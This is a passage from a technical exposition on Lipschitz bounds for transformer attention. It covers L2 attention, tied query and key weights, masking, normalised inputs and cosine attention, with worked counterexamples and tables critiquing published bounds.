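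Making W^Q and W^K nearly equal does not give a global Lipschitz constant either. Let W^K = 1 and W^Q = 1 + δ, and take the tokens t and (1 + 2δ)t. The same calculation gives J₁₂ = 1/2 − δ²t², which is unbounded in t for any nonzero δ. A smaller δ only means that t must be larger to produce the same slope. The slope reaches −99.5 at t = 10 when δ = 1, and at t = 1,000 when δ = 0.01.

L2 attention is Lipschitz when the matrices W_Q and W_K are equal, but not in general. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which builds an image classifier from Lipschitz parts, states this condition correctly. Brau and colleagues write the score with two separate matrices and call the result Lipschitz, which the example with t and 3t contradicts.

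Tying W^Q and W^K would not by itself make dot-product attention Lipschitz, since the dot-product examples with 0, t and −t already had W^Q = W^K = 1. Both L2 distance and tied weights are needed to keep a token's score with itself above its scores with all other tokens.

Tying the query and key weights limits what a head can express. The score of (i, j) equals the score of (j, i), and no token can give another token more weight than it gives itself. A head therefore can't attend mainly to the preceding word, for example. That word can at most get the same weight as the current one, and only if the two have the same query. Qi and colleagues object to L2 attention because they say this constraint limits expressiveness, and Kim and colleagues measured a small loss of accuracy from it.

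### The values must pass through the factor A

The matrix A looks like a technical convenience, and Kim and colleagues introduce it as something that the theorem needs. What happens without it?

A head's matrix W^Q has D rows and only D/H columns. With more than one head, W^Q therefore maps some directions in token space to zero, and moving a token in such a direction changes none of the head's scores. Two tokens can be extremely far apart in one of these directions and still score as close neighbours. The lemma doesn't bound this distance, because it limits only the spread of the y's.

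The Jacobian formula of Kim and colleagues lets us calculate a case, although they do not work one out themselves. Let D = 2, let the head have width 1, and let W^Q be the column (1, 0), so that the queries and keys read the first coordinate and ignore the second. Take the tokens

(0, 0), (1, t) and (−1, −t).

The scores depend only on the tokens' first coordinates, which are 0, 1 and −1. The first token therefore gives itself weight 0.576 and each of the others 0.212, whatever t is. But the output PX averages both coordinates. If the first token moves slightly to the right, its weight on (1, t) rises and its weight on (−1, −t) falls, which changes the second coordinate of its output. The derivative of that output coordinate with respect to the token's first coordinate is about 0.85t.

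For t = 100, moving the first token from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) changes its attention weights on the other two tokens from 0.2119 each to 0.2162 and 0.2077. The second coordinate of the output goes from 0 to 0.85, which is 85 times as far as the token moved. This ratio grows without bound as t increases, even though the query and key matrices are tied and every token attends to itself.

Here the slope grows with t, rather than with t² as in the earlier examples, because the distance affects only the values and not the scores. However, this failure can occur without a tie in the scores. It requires tokens that are similar in the directions a head uses to compute its scores but differ greatly in others, and such tokens may well occur when the head uses only a few directions.

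Multiplying PX by A removes this problem. In the example, A has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the multiplication deletes the second coordinate. In general, A removes from a head's values every direction that the head's query projection maps to zero.

Kim and colleagues argue that the factor does little harm in practice, because each head's output also passes through W^V, a matrix that training can set freely. This is right as far as size is concerned. If A stretches the values too much, W^V can shrink them again. But W^V comes after A and cannot bring back a direction that A has deleted. Together the two matrices give

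A W^V = W^Q M, where M = (W^Q)ᵀW^V/√(D/H).

M is a square matrix of width D/H, and if W^Q has full column rank, M can be any such matrix, given a suitable W^V. The values of a head are therefore always a linear transformation of its own queries. In ordinary attention, a head might compare tokens by their position in the text and pass on which word is at that position. Under L2 attention with the factor A, a head can pass on only the features it uses to compare tokens.

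Other heads use other directions, which may make up for much of the loss. Still, the guarantee depends on the restriction. For a single head with tied weights and a full-rank W^Q, the same formulas show that applying W^V directly to PX preserves the guarantee only if W^V has the form W^Q M. Any other W^V lets an invisible direction affect the output. If the layer has only one head and W^Q is invertible, no direction is invisible, and A only simplifies the bound.

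At least one well-known use of L2 attention leaves the factor out. *ViTGAN* (2021) describes an image generator that learns by competing with a second network, the discriminator, whose job is to tell generated images from real ones. To make the discriminator Lipschitz, its designers adopted L2 attention with tied weights, but they kept ordinary values, XW^V. Their tokens have 384 dimensions and each layer has 6 heads, so each head reads at most 64 directions and at least 320 are invisible to it. Unless training happens to align W^V with W^Q, heads of this kind have no global Lipschitz constant. (The discriminator normalises its tokens before each attention layer, which keeps them from growing without limit, so in that network the damage is smaller than the formula alone suggests.)

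The formula printed in *ViTGAN* also omits the square and the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since as written it would give the most weight to the most distant tokens. With these omissions and the missing factor, the theorem would not apply to an implementation copied from that page.

### A token must be able to attend to itself

A mask blocks attention between certain pairs of tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Kim and colleagues show that the bound still holds under most masks. If token i cannot attend to token j, then output i does not depend on x_j, and the corresponding block of the Jacobian is zero. Output i is the same as it would be if the masked tokens were removed, so its bound holds with N replaced by the number of tokens that i can attend to.

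In a model that generates text, this makes the bound smaller for early tokens than for late ones. The first token attends only to itself, so c = 0 and the head multiplies the token by A.

The one thing a mask must not do is hide a token from itself. The proof of the lemma fails if it does, for the same reason as with untied weights: no key is left at distance zero. Take the tokens 0, t and −t once more, with a = 1, and forbid the first token to attend to itself. The other two are equally far away, so each gets a weight of 1/2 at every t. The variance is t², and

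J₁₁ = 2t².

At t = 10 this is 200, three times the slope of ordinary dot-product attention at the same tokens. (When they state this condition in symbols, Kim and colleagues write that the pair (i, i) must belong to the set of masked pairs. By their own definition of that set it must not, and their explanation in words, that x_i attends to itself, is the correct version.)

The usual mask for text generation meets the condition because it includes the current token. *Support Tokens* analyses a strictly causal variant, in which a token attends only to its predecessors. That variant would not meet the condition if squared distances replaced its dot products. Cross-attention, used in many translation models, would not meet it either, because the queries come from one sequence and the keys from another, so a token's own key is not among the keys. With keys and values at t and −t and a query at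 0, the output again has slope 2t², even if both sequences use the same matrix.

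## How large is the Lipschitz bound of L2 attention?

For a single head whose weight norms are all 1, the two bounds in Theorem 3.2 of Kim and colleagues simplify to 4c + 1/√D in the ∞-norm and √N (4c + 1)/√D in the 2-norm. Here c again satisfies c · exp(c + 1) = N − 1.

We can write c as W₀((N − 1)/e), where W₀ is the Lambert function, which returns the number w for which w · exp(w) equals its input. (Kim and colleagues print N/e instead, which is the value for a sequence with one more token. This makes the bound slightly larger than necessary, but still valid.) For long sequences, c grows roughly as log N − log log N. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler but looser bound with log N in place of c. At N = 1,024, log N is 6.93 and c is 4.44, which makes the simpler bound in the 2-norm about 50% larger.

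The table gives values for one head of width 64 whose weight matrices are all the identity, so every weight norm is 1. The last column gives a slope that the layer actually reaches at one input, described below.

| N | c | Bound, ∞-norm | Bound, 2-norm | Slope reached, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | 3.14 | 12.7 | 24 | 0.81 |
| 1,024 | 4.44 | 17.9 | 75 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 6.36 | 25.6 | 331 | 1.61 |
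| 100,000 | 8.39 | 33.7 | 1,366 | 2.11 |

Image classifiers typically use a sequence length of 197: they cut a picture into 196 patches and add one token for the class. At that length, a change of size 0.01 in the input changes the output by at most 0.24 in the 2-norm.

The ∞-norm bound is much larger for random weight matrices than for identity matrices, even when both have a spectral norm of 1. A 64 × 64 matrix of random Gaussian numbers, scaled to that spectral norm, has a largest absolute row sum of nearly 4, compared with 1 for the identity. Four such factors, two from W^Q and one each from W^V and W^O, multiply the ∞-norm bound by more than 200, while the 2-norm bound doesn't change. Doubling every matrix in the layer multiplies each bound by 16. Going from one head to twelve, all with unit norms, raises the 2-norm bound by a factor of √12, from 24 to 82 at N = 197, whereas the ∞-norm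 bound depends only on the largest norm among the heads.

Each of these values holds only for one sequence length and one setting of the weights. Training changes the weights, and the theorem does not limit their norms, so a bound computed before training may not hold afterwards.

### How tight the ∞-norm bound is

Kim and colleagues compared the ∞-norm bound with the largest Jacobian norms they could find by optimisation. They set D = H = 1, fixed the weights to the identity, and varied N between 100 and 1,000. For each N, they drew 50 random inputs and used Adam to adjust each one to maximise the ∞-norm of the Jacobian. The true constant lies between the largest norm found this way and the theorem's bound. Plotted against log N, the five best results for each N rose with about the same slope as the bound but stayed below it. Kim and colleagues suggested that this gap arose because the search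 may have stopped at local maxima or because the factor in front of c may be too large.

In this one-dimensional setting, c is 2.636 for N = 101. The lemma's worst case, where all the other tokens are at squared distance c + 1 from the first, occurs when the first token is at 0, fifty are at 1.907 and fifty are at −1.907. The first output then has slope 2c + 1/(c + 1) = 5.55 with respect to its own token. Its slopes with respect to the other hundred tokens are each tiny, but their absolute values add up to 4.55. The row sum is therefore 10.09, compared with the theorem's bound of 11.54.

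For example, if the first token rises by 0.01 and all the others fall by 0.01, the first output moves from 0 to about 0.101, roughly ten times the change in any input number.

For any odd N, the same arrangement gives a row sum of

4c − 1 + 2/(c + 1),

which is always within 2 of the bound, 4c + 1. The factor 4 therefore cannot be lowered when D = H = 1, a point that Kim and colleagues left open.

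It is less clear how tight the bound is for wider heads. Converting between norms in the proof multiplies the bound by √(D/H), which cancels the division by √(D/H) in the scores. With width 64 and N = 197, the same arrangement along one coordinate reaches only 1.5, while the bound is 12.7. Other arrangements may do better, but Kim and colleagues did not run the search for wider heads.

### The factor √N in the 2-norm

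The Jacobian's 2-norm is at least the entry 2c + 1/(c + 1), so the Lipschitz constant also grows at least as fast as 2c in the 2-norm. No better proof could remove this growth, so L2 attention has no single Lipschitz constant that works for sequences of every length.

The true Lipschitz constant may not include the additional √N, because the stacking step that introduces it is exact only if all N outputs respond most strongly to the same change of the input. In the example with 101 tokens, however, the first output responds mainly to the first token, and the others respond mainly to tokens in their own group. The 2-norm of the whole Jacobian there is about 5.6, while the bound is 116.

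Kim and colleagues repeated their search in the 2-norm. The five best results varied more between starts than in the ∞-norm, which made the trend harder to read, but they appeared to grow with log N. The paper does not settle whether the search missed inputs where the function is much steeper or the √N factor in the bound is an artefact of the proof.

Castin and colleagues show that the √N factor in the bound for dot-product attention is tight for tokens of bounded size and sequences of reasonable length. In dot-product attention, every token can give nearly all its weight to the same token, so a small change in that token shifts all N outputs. This can't happen in tied L2 attention, because no token can give another more weight than it gives itself. The √N factor in the L2 bound is therefore more likely to be an artefact, though this doesn't prove it.

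The last column of the table applies the same arrangement to a head of width 64. At N = 1,024, the true constant in the 2-norm lies between 1.13 and 75. If it grows only with log N, it is probably much closer to 1.13.

### A second bound, and a problem with it

*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* addresses the question without Jacobians, by treating each sequence as a cloud of points and measuring the 1-Wasserstein distance between clouds. For two sequences of equal length, this is the smallest average distance between paired tokens, over all one-to-one pairings of the two sequences.

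Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, a later version of the same work, state the bound with all its factors. For tokens of dimension d, scores of −‖x_i − x_j‖² and no weight matrices, it comes to

2d · ( 0.858 √d · √(log N + 1/(2e)) + √d + 3 ),

where 0.858 is the steepest slope of the curve exp(−r²). At d = 64 this is about 3,460 for N = 197 and 3,750 for N = 1,024. It hardly depends on length but depends heavily on dimension, growing as d^(3/2). Kim and colleagues quote the result as √(D log N), which leaves out the factor d in front, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* gives √(log N) and drops the dimension altogether.

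*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* presents √(log N) as an improvement on the log N of Kim and colleagues. But the growth rate cannot be right, because the arrangement from the lemma contradicts it. Take d = 1 and 100,001 tokens, with one at 0, half of the rest at 3.064 and the other half at −3.064. Moving the first token by a small amount moves its output 16.9 times as far and barely affects the other outputs, so the distance between the clouds also grows by a factor of 16.9. The formula allows at most 13.9. Longer sequences make the conflict worse, since 2c grows almost as fast as 2 log N and eventually overtakes any multiple of √(log N). (For d = 64, the formula is so generous that this arrangement would not exceed it at any realistic length.)

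The approach can still compare sequences of different lengths, which the Jacobian cannot. Vuckovic and colleagues give the example of a language model that fills in "dog" after both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of". They hypothesize that attention may be too smooth for such a small change to move the output far enough, but they did not test this.

Later work has not replaced the 2021 bounds, and Luo and colleagues still gave them in their July 2026 review. In *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025) studied L2 attention with infinitely many tokens, where c is infinite and Theorem 3.2 gives no finite bound. They treat a deep stack of attention layers as a continuous flow and show that it is stable if the tokens start in a bounded region. For tokens with a Gaussian distribution, they prove that the variance can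 become infinite at a finite depth under dot-product attention but not under L2 attention. In their simplest dot-product example, the variance σ in each direction grows at the rate 2εσ², where ε is the scale of the values. With ε = 0.1 and a starting variance of 1, the variance becomes infinite at depth 5. These stability results do not lower the constant at a given N.

### Dividing by the bound

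An explicit bound is useful even when it is loose, because we can divide by it. The layer F divided by its bound has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever the weights are, and a further factor slightly below 1 makes it contractive. Kim and colleagues use the ∞-norm version because it is tighter. They recompute the bound from the current weights throughout training, so the guarantee keeps up with them. (They also trained language models with this layer, which needed more depth to reach similar accuracy.)

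When f is contractive, x + f(x) can be inverted from its output y by starting with x = y and repeatedly replacing x with y − f(x). The true input x* satisfies x* = y − f(x*), so each round multiplies the distance to x* by at most Lip(f). If Lip(f) is 0.5, seven rounds are enough to make the error 100 times smaller, compared with 44 rounds if Lip(f) is 0.9.

A transformer block is invertible only if its other parts are invertible too. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, does not raise the Lipschitz constant of the attention branch. Layer normalisation sits outside that branch in the original transformer, and Kim and colleagues suggest replacing it with an invertible form of normalisation.

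If the bound is ten times the true Lipschitz constant, dividing the layer by the bound leaves it with a constant of 0.1, so attention can change its input far less than invertibility allows.

*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* points out that repeatedly applying the same contractive layer drives every input to the same fixed point, which makes the result useless as a representation of the input. Models that rely on such a limit therefore feed the original input back in at every step.

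Kim and colleagues also tested how well inversion works without the division. They took layers with 8 heads, random weights and N = D = 64, multiplied their outputs by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and added the skip connection. For 128 inputs, they computed the output, ran the fixed-point procedure and recorded the largest error in the recovered input. L2 attention was invertible when the multiplier was small enough, but dot-product attention was not, with either random or trained weights.

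The choice of inputs favoured L2 attention. Each input had one token at zero and the rest at random, which is where the theorem predicts problems for dot-product attention, while the steepest inputs for L2 attention look different. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, success at these inputs does not guarantee success at others. Failure of the procedure also does not prove that no inverse exists. For example, if f(x) = 2x, the map x + f(x) is 3x, which is invertible, but the iteration x ← y − 2x doubles its error at every step.

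## Does the missing global bound matter when inputs are normalised?

Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when the norms of its token vectors are bounded. Nearly all transformers used in practice include a normalisation step that rescales each token vector to a roughly fixed norm, so the problem described in Kim and colleagues' theorem may never arise.

The most common normalisation step is LayerNorm. For a token x of D numbers with mean μ and variance σ²,

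LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Before γ and β act, the result has length at most √D, whatever the token was. With D = 768, that is 27.7. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean. The original transformer normalised tokens after each skip connection, and most newer ones do it just before each attention layer. As Castin and colleagues point out, attention receives normalised tokens either way, so its inputs lie in a ball whose radius R depends only on the normalisation step.

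*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* argues that restricting the inputs to a bounded set is no significant limitation, because the input space of a real model is finite and therefore bounded. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) relies on bounded inputs to show that a whole transformer is Lipschitz. Attention then has a Lipschitz constant, as do LayerNorm and the fully connected layers, and the product rule combines them. For some purposes, a finite constant is enough. The main theorem of *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, for instance, requires one but works however large it is.

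### A finite constant may still be useless

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that any continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on a compact set, but noted that this does not give the size of the constant. A robustness guarantee with a constant of a million is useless in practice. The constant also depends on the range of the inputs, so finding a tight bound would take new mathematical work.

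Kim and colleagues also raised a difficulty with stacked layers, which is that each attention layer's input region depends on the weights of the layers before it. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, for example, the step sizes that give an attention layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 depend on its input region. Kim and colleagues suggested keeping every layer's inputs in one fixed set with a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, but warned that its gradients vanish when it saturates.

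Normalisation largely removes this second difficulty because it keeps each layer's inputs in a known ball, whatever the earlier layers did. The size of the constant is a more serious concern.

### The bound on a ball

Castin and colleagues supplied the missing bound in their Theorem 3.3. Let A = W^K(W^Q)ᵀ/√(D/H) as before, and let V be the value matrix. If every token has length at most R, one head of dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm of at most

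√3 ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N ).

For an image classifier with N = 197 and ‖V‖ = 1, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 54 if ‖A‖R² = 1 and about 4,900 if ‖A‖R² = 100. The product ‖A‖R² is the largest magnitude an attention score can have, so a head with the larger value can concentrate its attention weights much more sharply on particular tokens.

The proof follows what happens to output i when every token j moves by a small vector ε_j. There are three effects:

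- The keys change, which alters the scores in row i. This moves the output by at most ‖A‖R² times the root mean square of the moves, weighted by row i of the attention matrix.
- The values change, which moves the output by at most that same root mean square.
- The query of token i changes, which moves the output by at most ‖A‖R² |ε_i|.

A single token may receive nearly all the weight in every row, so its move can count up to N times in the first two effects. The third counts each move once. Adding the three with the triangle inequality gives

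‖V‖ · ( ‖A‖R² (√N + 1) + √N ).

Castin and colleagues add them with a cruder inequality, which produces the √3, and state the theorem with 4N + 1 although their proof gives N + 1. The simpler formula gives a value two to three times smaller in every row of the table.

| ‖A‖R² | Theorem 3.3 | Triangle inequality | Bound that ignores length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 29 | 30 |
| 10 | 487 | 164 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
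| 100 | 4,865 | 1,518 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| 1,000 | 48,652 | 15,050 | 10⁸⁷² |

(All values are for N = 197 and ‖V‖ = 1. The last column is explained below.)

The lower rows are the realistic ones for pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two language models from 2018 and 2019. Castin and colleagues report that λR² is of the order of 100 to 1,000 for these models, where λ is the larger of the size of A's most negative real eigenvalue and an eighth of its largest positive one. No eigenvalue can exceed the spectral norm ‖A‖ in size, so ‖A‖R² is at least as large as λR².

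If a single head's A is a positive multiple of the identity, L2 attention doesn't need the extra factor A on the values. Without that factor, the L2 bound is √N(4c + 1), or about 190 at N = 197, whatever the multiple or the size of the tokens. The triangle-inequality bound for dot-product attention is below 190 as long as ‖A‖R² is under about 12. It is 8 times the L2 bound when ‖A‖R² is 100, and 79 times when ‖A‖R² is 1,000. So normalisation makes up for the missing global bound in heads with small scores, but not in heads with scores as large as those of BERT.

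### Inputs that reach the bound

An upper bound of 4,900 would matter little if the true constant were 5. Castin and colleagues use inputs that form two clusters to show that at least the bound's √N factor is necessary. One token sits alone and the other N − 1 share a second position. Both positions lie along an eigenvector of A, chosen so that the N − 1 tokens have much higher attention scores for the lone token than for one another. They therefore give it nearly all their attention weight, and their N − 1 outputs depend almost entirely on it.

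With N = 197 and V = I, moving the lone token by 0.01 moves 196 outputs by about 0.01 each. In the 2-norm that is a change of 0.14, or 14 times the size of the move. In general, the constant on the ball is at least

√(N − 1) / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−2λR²)).

This is at least half of √(N − 1) when N is at most 1 + exp(2λR²). That limit is about 10⁸⁶ tokens when λR² = 100, far more than any sequence used in practice, but only 8 tokens when λR² = 1.

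The pattern also resembles one seen in trained models. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that certain tokens, known as attention sinks, draw an excessive share of the attention.

Most of the remaining gap between 14 and 4,900 comes from the factor R². We can close much of it with an example in which many tokens split their weight equally between two others. Let A = −I, so that tokens give more weight to those pointing away from them, and let R = 10. One token is at (0, 10), one is at (0, −10) and the other 195 are at (10, 0). Each of the 195 has score 0 with the first two tokens and −100 with every token at (10, 0), so it splits its weight equally between the first two. Moving the first token from (0, 10) to (0.001, 10) lowers its score with each of the 195 by 0.01, which changes the second coordinate of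 their outputs from 0 to −0.05. Each output moves 50 times as far as the token did, and the 195 outputs together move 698 times as far.

The triangle inequality gives an upper bound of 1,518 here, which is at most about 2.2 times the true constant. All 197 tokens have length 10, so fixing token length doesn't exclude this input. Even for sequences of ordinary length, the output of dot-product attention on normalised inputs can change by several hundred times as much as the input does.

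However, with V = I, no single output can move by more than 2R = 20, so a slope of 50 can last for an input change of at most 0.4.

### Extremely long sequences

Theorem 3.3 grows without limit as N does. For very long sequences, Castin and colleagues therefore treat the tokens as a continuous distribution of mass rather than a list, following earlier work by Geshkovski and others. They obtain a bound that doesn't contain N at all:

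‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

However, this bound grows exponentially in R². If ‖A‖R² = 1, the bound is 30, which is tighter than Theorem 3.3 for any sequence longer than 58 tokens. If ‖A‖R² = 100, it is 2 × 10⁸⁹, which is tighter only for sequences of more than 10¹⁷⁰ tokens.

A better proof would not remove the exponential from the length-independent bound, because with two very unbalanced clusters and N close to exp(2λR²), the true Lipschitz constant grows at least as fast as (λ/2)R² exp(λR²). Castin and colleagues call this dependence on R catastrophic, but add that real sequences are far too short for it to occur. They also warn against making a layer 1-Lipschitz by dividing it by the length-independent bound, which would ruin its expressive power at ordinary lengths. Where the length is fixed, as in image classifiers, they describe dividing by the bound in Theorem 3.3 as a promising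 option, though at ‖A‖R² = 100 that still means dividing the layer's output by 4,900.

### Most directions are not steep

The steep inputs above depend on exact ties, which are rare. Castin and colleagues make this precise by multiplying every token in a sequence X by a growing factor R. Unless X belongs to a set of measure zero (one that a randomly chosen sequence has zero probability of falling in), the local Lipschitz constant at RX is eventually at most about ‖V‖√N, however large R gets. Only sequences in that set can keep the R² growth that Kim and colleagues used in their proof.

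If each token has a unique highest score, the variance in row i shrinks exponentially as R grows, which more than cancels the factor R². What remains is a layer in which each output copies one token, and its constant is at most √N when many outputs copy the same one. (The proof describes the exceptional sequences as those with a repeated token or a token for which Ax_i = 0. Distinct tokens can tie as well, but these cases also have measure zero.)

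This result applies only in the limit of infinite R. In a real model R is finite, and near-ties have nonzero measure. Suppose two tokens 2R apart compete for a query's attention and A is the identity times 100/R². If their scores are equal, the slope from the variance term is 100. If the scores differ by 5, the slope is still 2.7, and it becomes negligible only when the gap reaches about 10. Scores in this head range from −100 to 100, so a gap of under 5 between the top two is not unusual.

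Castin and colleagues consider the large-radius picture too simple for real attention. Trained heads tend to concentrate their weight, but usually on several tokens rather than one.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured how sharply attention's output can change with its input on ordinary text. From *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles, they cut ten non-overlapping passages for every even length from 2 to 100 tokens. They ran each passage through a model, recorded the tokens arriving at an attention layer, and computed the 2-norm of that layer's Jacobian. The models had 12 heads per layer and 768-dimensional tokens, so the Jacobian for 100 tokens is a 76,800 by 76,800 matrix. They used power iteration to avoid constructing the full matrix.

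On text, the local constant grew roughly as N^(1/4) in pretrained BERT, with and without a mask for text generation, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. From 2 to 100 tokens, N^(1/4) rises by a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for √N. Longer passages therefore make the layer steeper, but by less than in the worst case. Greater length doesn't necessarily raise the constant, which is 1 for every N if all N tokens are identical and V = I.

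They also searched for the worst inputs. Gradient ascent on the local Lipschitz constant worked poorly, so they built two-cluster inputs from the eigenvectors of one head, and the constant grew as √N on these inputs. For the two BERT models, they set R to 15.5 and 21.5, about the average length of real tokens at those layers. For the random GPT-2, growth was slower than √N at smaller R, so they used R = 100. Its real tokens have length 27.7, so this result lies outside what normalisation allows.

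The BERT results are more relevant, but they also use inputs placed directly at an attention layer, not ones produced by running a sentence through the model. When the chosen eigenvalue is positive, the construction also makes each token vector in the crowd half as long as the lone token's, so a normalisation step that gives every token the same length would never output these inputs.

In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than √N on ordinary text. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.3, which assumes a fixed R, because the average norm of GPT-2's tokens changed with the length of the passage even after LayerNorm. LayerNorm fixes a token's norm only before it applies γ and β. Castin and colleagues attribute the change in average norm to GPT-2's learned positional encoding, the vectors it adds to tokens to mark their place in the sequence. BERT learns such vectors too,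 so this is probably not the whole explanation.

These models are old, and 100 tokens is a short passage by current standards. If the N^(1/4) rate continued to hold, going from 100 to 100,000 tokens would multiply the constant by 5.6, compared with 32 at the worst-case rate. Nair measured nearly maximal softmax slopes in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which imply that it too has queries that split their attention. But those slopes leave out the distances between tokens, which also affect how steep the whole layer is. Yudin and colleagues obtain a tighter local bound on a vision transformer by including its actual attention weights. Neither result shows whether the N^(1/4) rate holds in today's language models.

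### LayerNorm can amplify small changes

So far we have considered only changes to tokens that are already normalised. A change to the model's input passes through LayerNorm first, and LayerNorm divides by the spread of the token's coordinates. If that spread is small, the division magnifies the change.

Kim and colleagues computed LayerNorm's Jacobian, which has a factor of 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the token's coordinates. When every entry of γ is 1 and D is at least 3, this factor is exactly the Jacobian's 2-norm. LayerNorm divides changes to a token by about 5 when σ = 5. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, it multiplies them by about 49 when σ = 0.02. The factor is largest when the token's coordinates are all equal, because σ is then 0 and the factor is 1/√ε, or about 316.

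For example, LayerNorm maps (5, 5, 5, 5) to (0, 0, 0, 0). Changing the token to (5.001, 4.999, 5.001, 4.999) gives about (0.30, −0.30, 0.30, −0.30), a change about 300 times as large. A larger ε lowers the maximum amplification but also weakens normalisation for tokens with a small spread. Some Lipschitz architectures replace LayerNorm.

In the ∞-norm, Kim and colleagues derive the bound

ε^(−1/2) · max|γ| · (D² − 2)/D,

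which is about 243,000 for D = 768, ε = 10⁻⁵ and max|γ| = 1. They call it loose, and it is. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the last term of the Jacobian replaces most of the factor D with √D and lowers the bound to about 9,400.

Without ε, there is no global Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues write RMSNorm without it, and observe that RMSNorm followed by attention is the same as projecting each token onto the unit sphere and applying attention with rescaled weights. They suggest bounding the combination by applying their theorem with R = 1, but this bounds only the attention step. The projection can send two tokens near zero to points far apart, however close together the tokens are. In one dimension, for example, it sends 0.001 to 1 and −0.001 to −1.

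For a head with ‖A‖R² = 100 and N = 197, the attention bound of 1,518 and the LayerNorm factor of 316 multiply to about 480,000. Each is a worst case for a different step, and a typical token may be far from both. But a guarantee has to account for these worst cases unless they can be ruled out. Over twelve such layers, the product rule that *Semantic Smoothing* applies to bounded inputs gives a finite constant of about 10⁶⁸.

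## How else can attention be given a Lipschitz bound?

Dot-product attention becomes steep when tokens are long, because their length enters the scores and then the values. L2 attention deals with this by changing the score. Four other methods keep the dot product and control length somewhere else: in a divisor under the scores, in the queries, keys and values, in the weight matrices, or in the size of the layer's output. (Some designs avoid the problem by replacing attention altogether.)

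Most of what follows relies on one inequality. If a small change in the input moves every score in row i by at most s, each weight P_ij changes by P_ij times the gap between the change in score j and the average score change. Averaged with the weights in row i, as the score changes are, these gaps have size at most s, so the output moves by at most s times the length of the longest value vector. If the value vectors also move by up to v, the output moves by at most v more.

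A convenient measure of input change here is δ, the largest distance that any one token moves. Unlike the 2-norm, δ doesn't add up changes over tokens, so it doesn't grow just because the sequence is longer.

### Dividing the scores by the size of the input

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021) proposed rescaling the scores by the norms of the inputs, in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*. They tested it on graph networks, where each token is a node. Qi and colleagues list the method alongside L2 attention as earlier work on more stable attention.

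In the simplest version of the idea, the score of the pair (i, j) is

β · x_iᵀA x_j / R²,

where R is the length of the longest token in the current input, A has spectral norm 1, and β sets how sharp the attention can be. No score can exceed β in size.

If every token moves by at most δ, the product x_iᵀA x_j changes by at most 2Rδ, which changes the score by at most 2βδ/R. The divisor changes too, since R can move by δ, and this adds at most another 2βδ/R. The scores therefore move by at most 4βδ/R. The longest value (taking the tokens as values) has length R, so by the inequality above the output moves by at most

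δ + R · 4βδ/R = (1 + 4β)δ.

R cancels, and the bound holds for all inputs and every sequence length. The query and key matrices can differ. In the 2-norm, the bound is at most √N times larger.

At the tokens 0, t and −t, the slope of the first output is now (1 + 2β)/3 for every t. When β = 1, the slope is 1, whereas ordinary dot-product attention has a slope of 67 at t = 10.

The drawback is that the tokens share one divisor. If one token has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1, the scores among the rest are at most β/1,000,000, and each of those tokens averages the whole sequence almost evenly. A model that generates text also has to compute R separately for each token, using only the tokens up to that point. Otherwise a later token could change an earlier output through the divisor.

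### Cosine similarity, with a smoothing term

LipsFormer, the image classifier of Qi and colleagues, divides each vector by its own length instead. The query of token i is

q_i = x_iW^Q / √(‖x_iW^Q‖² + ε),

and the keys and values have the same form. The score is τ q_i·k_j, which is τ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, apart from the effect of ε. The layer then multiplies the weighted average of the values by a number ν. Qi and colleagues used τ = 12 in their main experiments, so one weight can still be e²⁴ times another, and attention can be very sharp.

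All queries, keys and values now have length below 1. The normalisation itself is steepest at zero, where it multiplies a change by 1/√ε. Applying the inequality again gives a bound of

ν (‖W^V‖ + τ‖W^Q‖ + τ‖W^K‖) / √ε,

with δ as the measure of change. It contains no N and needs no tied weights.

Qi and colleagues print a much larger bound for the 2-norm:

(2ν/√ε) · [ N(N − 1)τ‖W^K‖ + (N − 1)τ‖W^Q‖ + N‖W^V‖ ].

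For N = 197, ε = 10⁻⁶, ν = 1 and unit weight norms, this is about 930 million. The growth with N² comes from the proof, which bounds the matrices in each block of the Jacobian separately and then adds up the blocks. But cosine attention is just dot-product attention on vectors of length below 1, so the triangle-inequality bound for tokens in a ball applies, with τ in place of ‖A‖R². That gives 194, and the normalisation multiplies it by 1,000. The result, 194,000, is about 4,800 times smaller than the printed bound and grows only as √N. (The printed proof also stops at the part of the Jacobian that belongs to one output token and leaves out the stacking step. The theorem survives because it is so loose.)

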